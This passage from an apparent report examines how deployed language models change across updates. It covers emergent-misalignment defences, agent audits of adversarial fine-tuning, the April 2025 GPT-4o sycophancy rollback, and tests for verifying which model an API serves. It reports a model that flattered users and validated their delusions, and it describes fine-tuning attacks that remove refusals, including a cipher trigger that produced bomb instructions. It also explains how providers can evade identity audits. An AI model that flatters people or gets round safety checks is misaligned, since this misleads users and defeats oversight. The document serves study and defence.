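where α sets the strength. Because the added vector already supplies the persona, bad training answers give the weights less reason to move towards it, and the provider removes the vector before release. This isn't expensive. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a run on 4,681 malicious examples with a 7-billion-weight model took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

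*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared preventive steering with other defences, including a penalty for giving different answers from the original model and mixing in 5% of good examples. These examples were chosen because misaligned models assigned them a much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers after training on four harmful data sets, along with results on two harmless tasks. The first task was algebra with swapped symbols, so that a plus sign might mean division, and the second was school maths with reinforcement learning, on which the model scored 66.3% before training.

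| Defence | Misaligned answers | Swapped-symbol algebra | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| Penalty for different answers | 1.6% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 38.5% | 91.3% (random examples) |

The penalty stopped the model from learning anything that differed greatly from its old behaviour. Steering worked very well with ordinary fine-tuning but ruined reinforcement learning, and at a lower strength the model failed to improve. Mixing in good examples had the fewest drawbacks. Most of these results come from single runs. The models had 3 to 7 billion weights, though a 32-billion-weight model showed a similar pattern for misalignment.

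Stopping training early may be simpler still. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models that were tested at regular intervals as they learned to write insecure code. On average, 93% of the learning happened before broad misalignment appeared, so a provider could release the last checkpoint that passes the test. This works only if the test can detect the misalignment, and Dubiński's conditionally misaligned models would have passed a test made up of the standard questions.

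*TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) repeats fine-tuning after a first attempt has gone wrong. It identifies the words that the first attempt made much more likely, then starts again from the original model without training it to predict those words. Misalignment fell 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model, while ignoring the same number of random words had no effect. The provider has to train twice but only needs to release the second model.

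### Auditing fine-tuning jobs

Some customers may fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. Providers already filter training data and test fine-tuned models, but an attacker can get past both by using examples that look harmless individually. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, rated the danger of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10. It audited eight attacks and five harmless jobs 20 times each. All the attacks had passed OpenAI's own checks.

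| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions and harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these except the unadapted requests, plus data summaries and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

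The training data matters so much because it can reveal how to trigger the harmful behaviour. In one case the agent worked out a cipher from three training examples and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave instructions in the same cipher. An auditor who asked only ordinary questions would have seen nothing wrong. The hardest attack to catch trained the model on number sequences that were written by a misaligned model and contained no visible hint of harm.

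Because most customers are honest, even a 1% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged jobs are harmless. If 20 of 10,000 jobs are attacks, the agent would catch about 11 and flag about 100 harmless jobs. The rate is uncertain, since the study had only 100 audits of harmless jobs and 1% of them is a single audit. Some false alarms were partly justified, because the agent had noticed that harmless fine-tuning had weakened a model's refusals. A provider might want to hold back such a model even though the customer did nothing wrong.

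Combining several audits catches more attacks than relying on one. A second agent that reviewed ten audits of the same job and could investigate further caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Egler and colleagues still think attackers could often evade the system, and they suggest adding probes and model diffing.

### Regression tests and staged release

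A regression test runs the same prompts through the old and new models to find anything that got worse. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt is more informative than comparing two averages. Suppose the old model refuses 980 of 1,000 harmful requests and the new one refuses 970. If ten requests switched from refusal to compliance and none switched the other way, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 500 tests. If 25 switched from refusal to compliance and 15 switched the other way, the split would occur by chance about once in seven tests. An operator who keeps only the two averages can't distinguish these cases.

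Such a test finds only faults that its prompts can bring out, so developers can also release an update in stages, starting with a small share of users. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A popular service can reach that number quickly, but somebody still has to recognise the fault and be willing to stop the release. OpenAI ran offline tests and trials with users before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but still released a model that flattered people.

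## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, and about 500 million people used the service each week. On 25 April OpenAI finished rolling out a retrained version under the same name. On 28 April it began withdrawing that version because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained what happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and much more fully a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

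The rollout began on Thursday 24 April, and users complained almost as soon as it was complete. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Willison (2025) cited a Reddit user's joke plan to sell "shit on a stick", which the model called genius. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

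Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A new prompt alone would probably not have been enough. In The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin points out that flattery learned in fine-tuning is in the weights, so developers can't simply switch it off.

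### What changed in training

OpenAI fine-tunes its models on good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Some signals score an answer for correctness or safety, and others for whether users like it, so the model's character depends on how much each signal counts.

The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, each of which had looked beneficial. They included fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

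An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.4 higher. If the main signal counts for 75% of the total and the ratings for 25%, the candid answer leads by

0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.125.

Now a second change moves another 25% of the total to a signal with the same bias as the ratings. The lead becomes

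0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.05,

so training now favours flattery. A developer who tested either change alone would have found the candid answer still ahead.

OpenAI hasn't published the real proportions, and its two statements differ slightly on how new the ratings were. In the first, it described them as a normal part of training and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it said it had added the ratings signal in this update.

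### What the release tests found

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the new version. The last was an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new model while the rest keep the old one.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Staff who know OpenAI's behaviour guidelines spend time talking to the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
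| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No separate result published, but they didn't stop the release |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made this research part of its release testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had already developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

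The A/B test couldn't fill the gap because it measured user approval, and users approved of the flattery. A trial ten times as large would only have made OpenAI more confident in releasing the update, which was the wrong decision.

The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results, but the employees describe a much more specific warning.

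The model had good test results, but a few people had unfavorable impressions of it. OpenAI released it because trial users liked it, and later described this as the wrong decision. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the new version made people more likely to return each day, a measure that mattered to the product team.

OpenAI had full access to the weights, knew it had changed them and tested the new version before releasing it, so it would have satisfied any rule that only required a re-test after each update. But the release tests did not measure the model's tendency to flatter, f, in either the old version, f(θ), or the new one, f(θ').

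### The version OpenAI went back to

Rolling back helps only as far as the earlier checkpoint is better. OpenAI restored its late-March version, which was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had blamed "the last couple of" updates for the flattery. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding over its predecessors. It adjusted that version's system prompt instead, though it later conceded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

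A regression test against the previous version can miss this kind of gradual change. If each of four updates makes flattering answers three percentage points more common, no single comparison looks alarming, but together the updates add 12 points. Comparing every new version with the same early checkpoint would show the cumulative increase.

Withdrawing the April version didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people becoming absorbed in delusional conversations with ChatGPT throughout the spring and summer, although the April version was in general use for only a few days. Their newspaper, The New York Times, found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including three who died. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces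 42-State Probe* (2026).

Some users still preferred GPT-4o. They complained when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, and OpenAI brought it back within a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### One name, several models

A test result for "GPT-4o" could refer to any of several models. OpenAI said it had made five major updates since May 2024, but didn't make clear whether that count included the April 2025 update. Its *Model Release Notes* list five before the April update.

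| Date | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| 12 August 2024 | Users tend to prefer the new version, but OpenAI can't yet describe exactly how its answers differ |
| 3 September 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory |
| 20 November 2024 | More natural writing, better work with files |
| 29 January 2025 | More recent knowledge, better at images, maths and science, more emoji |
| 27 March 2025 | Better at coding and following instructions, clearer style, fewer emoji |
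| 25 April 2025 | Better at deciding when to save memories and at maths and science, with "subtle changes" to how it responds |

None of these notes included a safety result or a warning about a drawback, and the April note didn't mention the new reward signal. Neowin (2025) observed that OpenAI hadn't shared new benchmark results for that update either. A company that had tested GPT-4o in 2024 couldn't have told from these notes whether its results were still valid.

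### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve each new version's behaviour before launch. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality would block a release even if trial users liked the model. OpenAI would also give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its guidelines. It would let volunteers try some versions early, in an "alpha" phase, and would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

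OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes the fixed test less convincing, just as a probe's results are less convincing after the probe has been used in training. The figures from real conversations are better evidence, though OpenAI calls them preliminary.

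Communication improved more slowly. Many release notes from 2025 and 2026 contain only a few sentences about style and mention no limitations. In the May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, OpenAI mainly promises answers that are easier to read and more natural. However, in October 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of safety results for the 15 August and 3 October versions of its default model. When it changed the default again in August 2026, it released a separate system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), which distinguishes versions by month because older ones were still in use in other products. By November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* listed several documents about incremental updates, including one for the 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna.

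Outsiders can't easily check whether behaviour problems now block releases, since a cancelled release may leave no public record. The release notes up to August 2026 don't mention an alpha phase for volunteers.

### Could an internal inspection have caught it?

Nobody has published a test of internal methods on the April version, so whether they would have detected its flattery is conjecture, including Jiralerspong and Bricken's suggestion that model diffing could have flagged it. Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders already existed in April 2025, but the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining came later.

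The closest published experiment dates from December 2025. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied an OpenAI model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They didn't identify it as the April version. They collected 148 pairs of answers, each with one appropriate and one undesirable answer to the same prompt, and looked for the autoencoder features that favoured the undesirable ones. For a feature with direction d, they estimated its contribution to an answer at each token of the prompt as

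−(g·d)((a − ā)·d).

Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to a. The loss is higher when the model assigns the answer a lower probability. The estimate is large when the feature is unusually active and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. The researchers then subtracted the estimate for the appropriate answer from the estimate for the undesirable one.

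Many of the 100 features with the largest differences changed the behaviour when the researchers steered with them. Adding the strongest feature to a separate, well-behaved model increased undesirable validation by 40%.

These features help explain unwanted validation, but the method would have been a poor early warning because it requires examples of the bad answers, so somebody must already have noticed the problem. The strongest feature was also easy to misread. The researchers called it "provocative" because it was most active on heated political writing and was associated with words such as "outrage" and "screaming". An inspector who saw it become more active after an update would have been unlikely to suspect flattery.

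Ranking features by how much their activity differed between the two models doesn't require examples of bad answers, but it found fewer features that affected the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect it to do even worse after broad fine-tuning, when a model learns many things at once. The April update combined changes to data, memory and rewards, so it was probably closer to broad fine-tuning than to narrow fine-tuning.

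Comparing the old and new models' answers would have been easier. Users noticed the flattery in ordinary conversations within days, so the method that Kempf and colleagues later tested might well have found it. The comparison would still have understated the problem, because the March version was sycophantic too. Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but also asks what such tests would have shown.

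OpenAI has since worked on finding faults that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to look for signs of model misbehaviour in users' responses. This could catch faults that annoy users, but may be less effective at catching flattery they enjoy.

### Later faults in weights and settings

In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back another update less than a week after deploying it. The update, to the small reasoning model o4-mini, was meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring found an increase in content flags.

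A less serious fault lasted much longer. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward signal for "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

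The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it had to add an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress mentions of goblins. These mentions were harmless, but a more dangerous habit could spread in the same way if it were rewarded, and a test confined to the rewarded personality would not detect the spread.

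A change in settings can also make a model behave differently. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned when users chose the "Extended" option, and took 25 days to restore the earlier level. The weights hadn't changed, but a user who saw only the answers couldn't easily have known that.

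## How outsiders can tell which model is running

An inspection report helps a customer only if the service runs the model the inspectors examined. The provider knows which weights it has loaded, but customers, researchers and regulators usually see only a model's name and its answers. They have to trust the name, test the answers or ask the provider for proof.

### Fixed names and moving names

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a name that points to the newest version, so the model behind it can change while the customer's software stays the same. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google's list of Gemini models describe how each company handled both in 2026.

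| Provider | Fixed names | Moving names |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay the same for as long as the name exists | Aliases for models before the 4.6 generation point to the newest dated snapshot |
| OpenAI | Each release has its own name, such as gpt-6.1-sol, and OpenAI recommends these for products | chat-latest follows the model in ChatGPT and changes regularly |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | Names ending in "latest" switch with every release, after two weeks' notice by email |

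Outsiders can't tell from the format of a model's name whether it refers to a fixed snapshot or is an alias. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, though neither name includes a date. OpenAI announced a snapshot for chat-latest five times between May and October 2026, so a test of "chat-latest" is hard to interpret without its date.

Even when a model's name stays the same, other parts of the system can change. Anthropic warns that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and slightly alter a model's behaviour. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 and said the weights were unchanged. In September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, it fixed a fault in how they processed images. It kept the same model names and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

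Snapshots also expire. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company told customers in June 2026 that it would remove three older image models in December. A customer who has paid for an inspection of a snapshot will therefore eventually have to move to another model.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known evidence that hosted models change. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The researchers told the models to reason step by step, but the June version of GPT-4 just answered yes or no, so its answers averaged 4 characters, down from 638 in March.

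Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had measured behaviour rather than ability, which fine-tuning can suppress without removing. The first version of the study had tested the models only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 non-primes and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so both were about equally bad at identifying primes. The study had also marked the June version down in programming for adding text around its code, without checking whether the code was correct.

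Chen and colleagues revised their test to include 500 non-primes, and the figures above come from that version. The revised test still shows a large drop for GPT-4, probably because the two teams chose different non-primes. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes above 30. Chen's team drew theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of non-primes are even or end in 5, and about 95% have a factor below 30. Much of the March model's 84% could therefore have come from easy cases.

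The objection matters less to someone relying on an old test result. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that a change in behaviour can break a product just as a loss of ability can. OpenAI conceded that July that some tasks might get worse after an update, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But the study compared two snapshots that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it couldn't show whether providers change models silently.

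To tell whether the model behind a name has changed, outsiders have to test it repeatedly. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some of them daily. Chen and colleagues report that most of the shifts it found were small, under 5%. Repeating benchmarks is expensive, though. A later project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

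### Comparing samples of text

A cheaper approach is to ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the commercial service. For each pair of answers to one prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. They then compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity between two answers from the trusted copy, plus the average similarity between two answers from the service, minus twice the average similarity between an answer from each:

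MMD = E[k(y, y')] + E[k(z, z')] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y' are answers from the trusted copy, z and z' are answers from the service, k counts the matching positions, and E is the average.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and an answer from each match at 11. The MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If the service ran the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and the MMD would be about zero. To find out whether 4 could be chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating the split perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 4 or more, the auditor concludes that the models differ.

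This test typically detected 77.4% of changes such as quantisation and watermarking, using 25 prompts with ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where providers offer a model) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those from Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the answers from one differed from the real Llama 3 8B's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than $1. The test couldn't determine the cause, which might have been quantisation, a faulty setting or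 a different model. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the researchers say the company didn't see the work before publication.

A provider can evade this test by secretly using a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for a share ρ of them, the MMD shrinks to ρ² times its full value. At 20%, that leaves 0.2² = 4% of the signal, so the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this with a quantised 70-billion-weight Llama model. At 20% substitution, the test raised an alarm no more often than it would have for an honest provider.

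They found that other text-based tests were weaker still. A classifier trained to recognise models by their style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised copy. Asking a model to identify itself fails if a hidden prompt tells it to give another name. Benchmark scores hardly differed, at 78.17% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 and 77.84% for a quantised copy. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

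### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. These show small changes much sooner than the text does, because a model can become slightly less sure of a word and still choose it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the logarithms of the probabilities. They repeat this several times in each of two periods, average the values for each token, and calculate

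S = average over tokens of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|.

If one token's average falls from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's rises from −1.40 to −1.28, S is 0.12. Random reshuffling again shows whether chance could produce a value that large.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others on 290 altered versions of five small models. The AUC measures how well each test distinguished changed models from unchanged ones.

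| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking probabilities could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. All three tests had trouble with LoRA adapters, which moved the weights about as far in 256 steps as full fine-tuning did in one. This weakness matters because adapters did far more harm than quantisation to the probes Duan tested. However, Chauvin's team used a very low learning rate, so a typical customer's adapter should be easier to detect.

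The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and 34 of these affected open-weight models run by hosting companies. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change. Two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37 involved new weights. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a harmless change to the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

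Providers can also prevent this kind of monitoring. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin's team could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned token probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them and doesn't let customers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

### Same weights, different answers

These tests look for any difference in a model's output, but output can differ for several reasons even when nobody has changed the weights. The most obvious is random sampling, which is why auditors need many answers per prompt. Answers can still differ when the model always chooses the most likely token. When Cai and colleagues tested two small models this way on 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from local copies.

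The remaining variation comes from hardware and software. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects how the processor rounds its sums. Successive requests may also go to different kinds of processor. These effects made GPT-4.1's probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuate around stable averages for two weeks. Averaging removes such fluctuations, but a lasting change of processor can look like a new model.

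A model's hidden instructions also affect its answers. Chauvin and colleagues report that three times in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. A test of Grok's answers could have detected these changes but not distinguished them from retraining. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own temperature, default prompts and software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares a service with one reference set-up may therefore accuse an honest provider.

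*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of the answers came from another model, using an audit designed to ignore such choices.

| What the operator changed | Estimated share from another model | Audits that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, slightly | 4% | 8% |
| Temperature, to a much higher value | 11% | 30% |
| Temperature, to zero | 30% | 60% |
| Reasoning effort | 14% | 61% |
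| The model itself, for every request | 53% | 78% |

The audit is robust to small changes in temperature. But it raised an alarm almost as often for a change in reasoning effort, which providers do adjust, as for a different model. When every answer came from a different model, the audit estimated that only about half did.

Outsiders also need something to compare the service's answers with. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that draws about 100 answers from a local copy of the model for each answer from the service. DiFR's own method reduces the effect of chance by giving both sides the same random seed. Outsiders can't use either method if the weights are secret. They can only compare a closed model with its own earlier output, so inspectors should save a large set of answers, and token probabilities if available, on the day they examine it. Users of chat apps have even less information.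 *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify models using only the summaries of their reasoning.

### A fingerprint for the weights

A provider can offer outsiders proof of which model it is running. The first step is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, here the one containing the model's weights. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and constructing another file with the same hash should be infeasible. An inspector with access to the weights can compute their hash and print it in the report, even if the model is secret, because the hash doesn't reveal the weights.

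The hash has to cover everything that determines the computation, including any adapter, its scaling constant and the tokenizer. Even then, it identifies only a file, so a provider can publish the hash of the inspected weights and load different ones.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how some processors can report what they are running. The processor hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one before sending any data. The hardware also encrypts the memory, so the operator can't alter the program while it runs.

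To link this to an inspection, the measured software must check the hash of the weights and load them only if it matches the inspected model's hash. Cai and colleagues therefore think providers need to use open-source software, which outsiders can read, and publish their models' hashes.

The loss of speed is small. Cai's team ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor, and the model lost 15.4% of its speed with a single request but only 2.9% with 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of processor. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the loss at close to zero for a 70-billion-weight model.

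Customers have to trust the manufacturer instead of the provider. According to the survey, manufacturers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attacks. This weakness may be acceptable to a hospital that wants to keep its data from a cloud company's software, but it is more serious when the suspected party owns the machines and can open them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, which binds it to a specific set of weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. It can then send a proof with each answer that the committed weights produced that answer.

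Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it, which is what makes such proofs practical to verify. Suppose a server claims that multiplying two 4096 × 4096 tables A and B gives C. Repeating the multiplication takes 4096³, or about 69 billion, small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random vector r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

which takes about 50 million. A wrong C will almost never pass. Proof systems apply related random checks to committed numbers, so the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

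Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In 2022, proving one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes, according to Gao and colleagues. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B. The proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to check.

Newer designs reduce the work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, so many machines can share the job, but it gives proof sizes only for layers up to 768 numbers wide, far narrower than those of Llama-2-7B. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is meant for commercial services, and its work depends on the weights an answer used, which helps with models that activate only some of their parts for each token.

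The lightweight protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* gives up complete proof. The provider commits to all intermediate activations, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a randomly chosen path through the network. The checker verifies the arithmetic along that path in about 12 milliseconds. Each proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, and reveals a few of the weights.

Customers can check a random sample of answers instead of requiring a proof for every one. If a provider uses another model for 5% of requests and commits to each answer before learning which ones the customer will check, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one answer from the other model. At zkLLM's speed, 60 proofs would take about six and a half hours, which is too slow for a chat but feasible for an occasional audit of a small model. For the largest commercial models, trusted hardware is the more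 realistic option for now.

### After a match or a mismatch

If the hash, attestation or proof matches, the inspection report applies to the model in use. The report may still be wrong or incomplete, and a model with a fault that the inspectors missed would pass every identity check.

A mismatch shows that the running model isn't the one the report describes, but not whether it is worse. A quantised copy and a model retrained on insecure code both fail the same check, although the quantised copy probably behaves much like the original. If OpenAI had published hashes in April 2025, users would have known at once that GPT-4o had changed, but they couldn't have learned from the hashes that it had become more flattering. Somebody still has to compare the two versions, as Kempf and colleagues did with Gemini's answers, or inspect the new one.

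Researchers are also working on proofs of how a model was trained, which could link new weights to inspected ones. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests such a method on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. For a 512-token sample, proving the parts of the computation that the method covers took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. A regulator could use a complete proof to confirm that a company had trained the inspected model only on the data it declared. But a company could truthfully declare harmless data and the model could still lose some of its refusals, as the customers' models did in Qi's experiments.

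## When a changed model must be assessed again by law

A hash or a proof can show that a company is running new weights, but the law determines whether the model must be assessed again. If every change required a new assessment, a company that retrains its model each week would always be under assessment, but if hardly any did, an approval could stay in force long after the model it described had been replaced. Lawmakers and regulators have tried three main approaches. Under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the company planned the change and on what the change affects. For general-purpose models, the European Commission looks mainly at who made the change and how much computation it took. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device in advance.

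### Substantial modification

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products and systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. For most Annex III purposes, the provider does this itself, without an outside body.

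The AI Act treats a system as new after a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. As Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Article 3(23) defines a change made after the system goes on the market as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

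Article 43(4) deals with systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider predetermined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Other changes can still be substantial.

Neither test refers to weights. A provider can update every weight without invalidating the assessment if it planned for the update, but a new menu setting might invalidate the assessment. Schnurr's main example is a retailer that uses an AI system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

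| Change to the recruitment system | New weights? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| It also rates existing staff for promotion, using new data, and analyses applicants' videos | Probably | Likely, if the first assessment didn't cover this |
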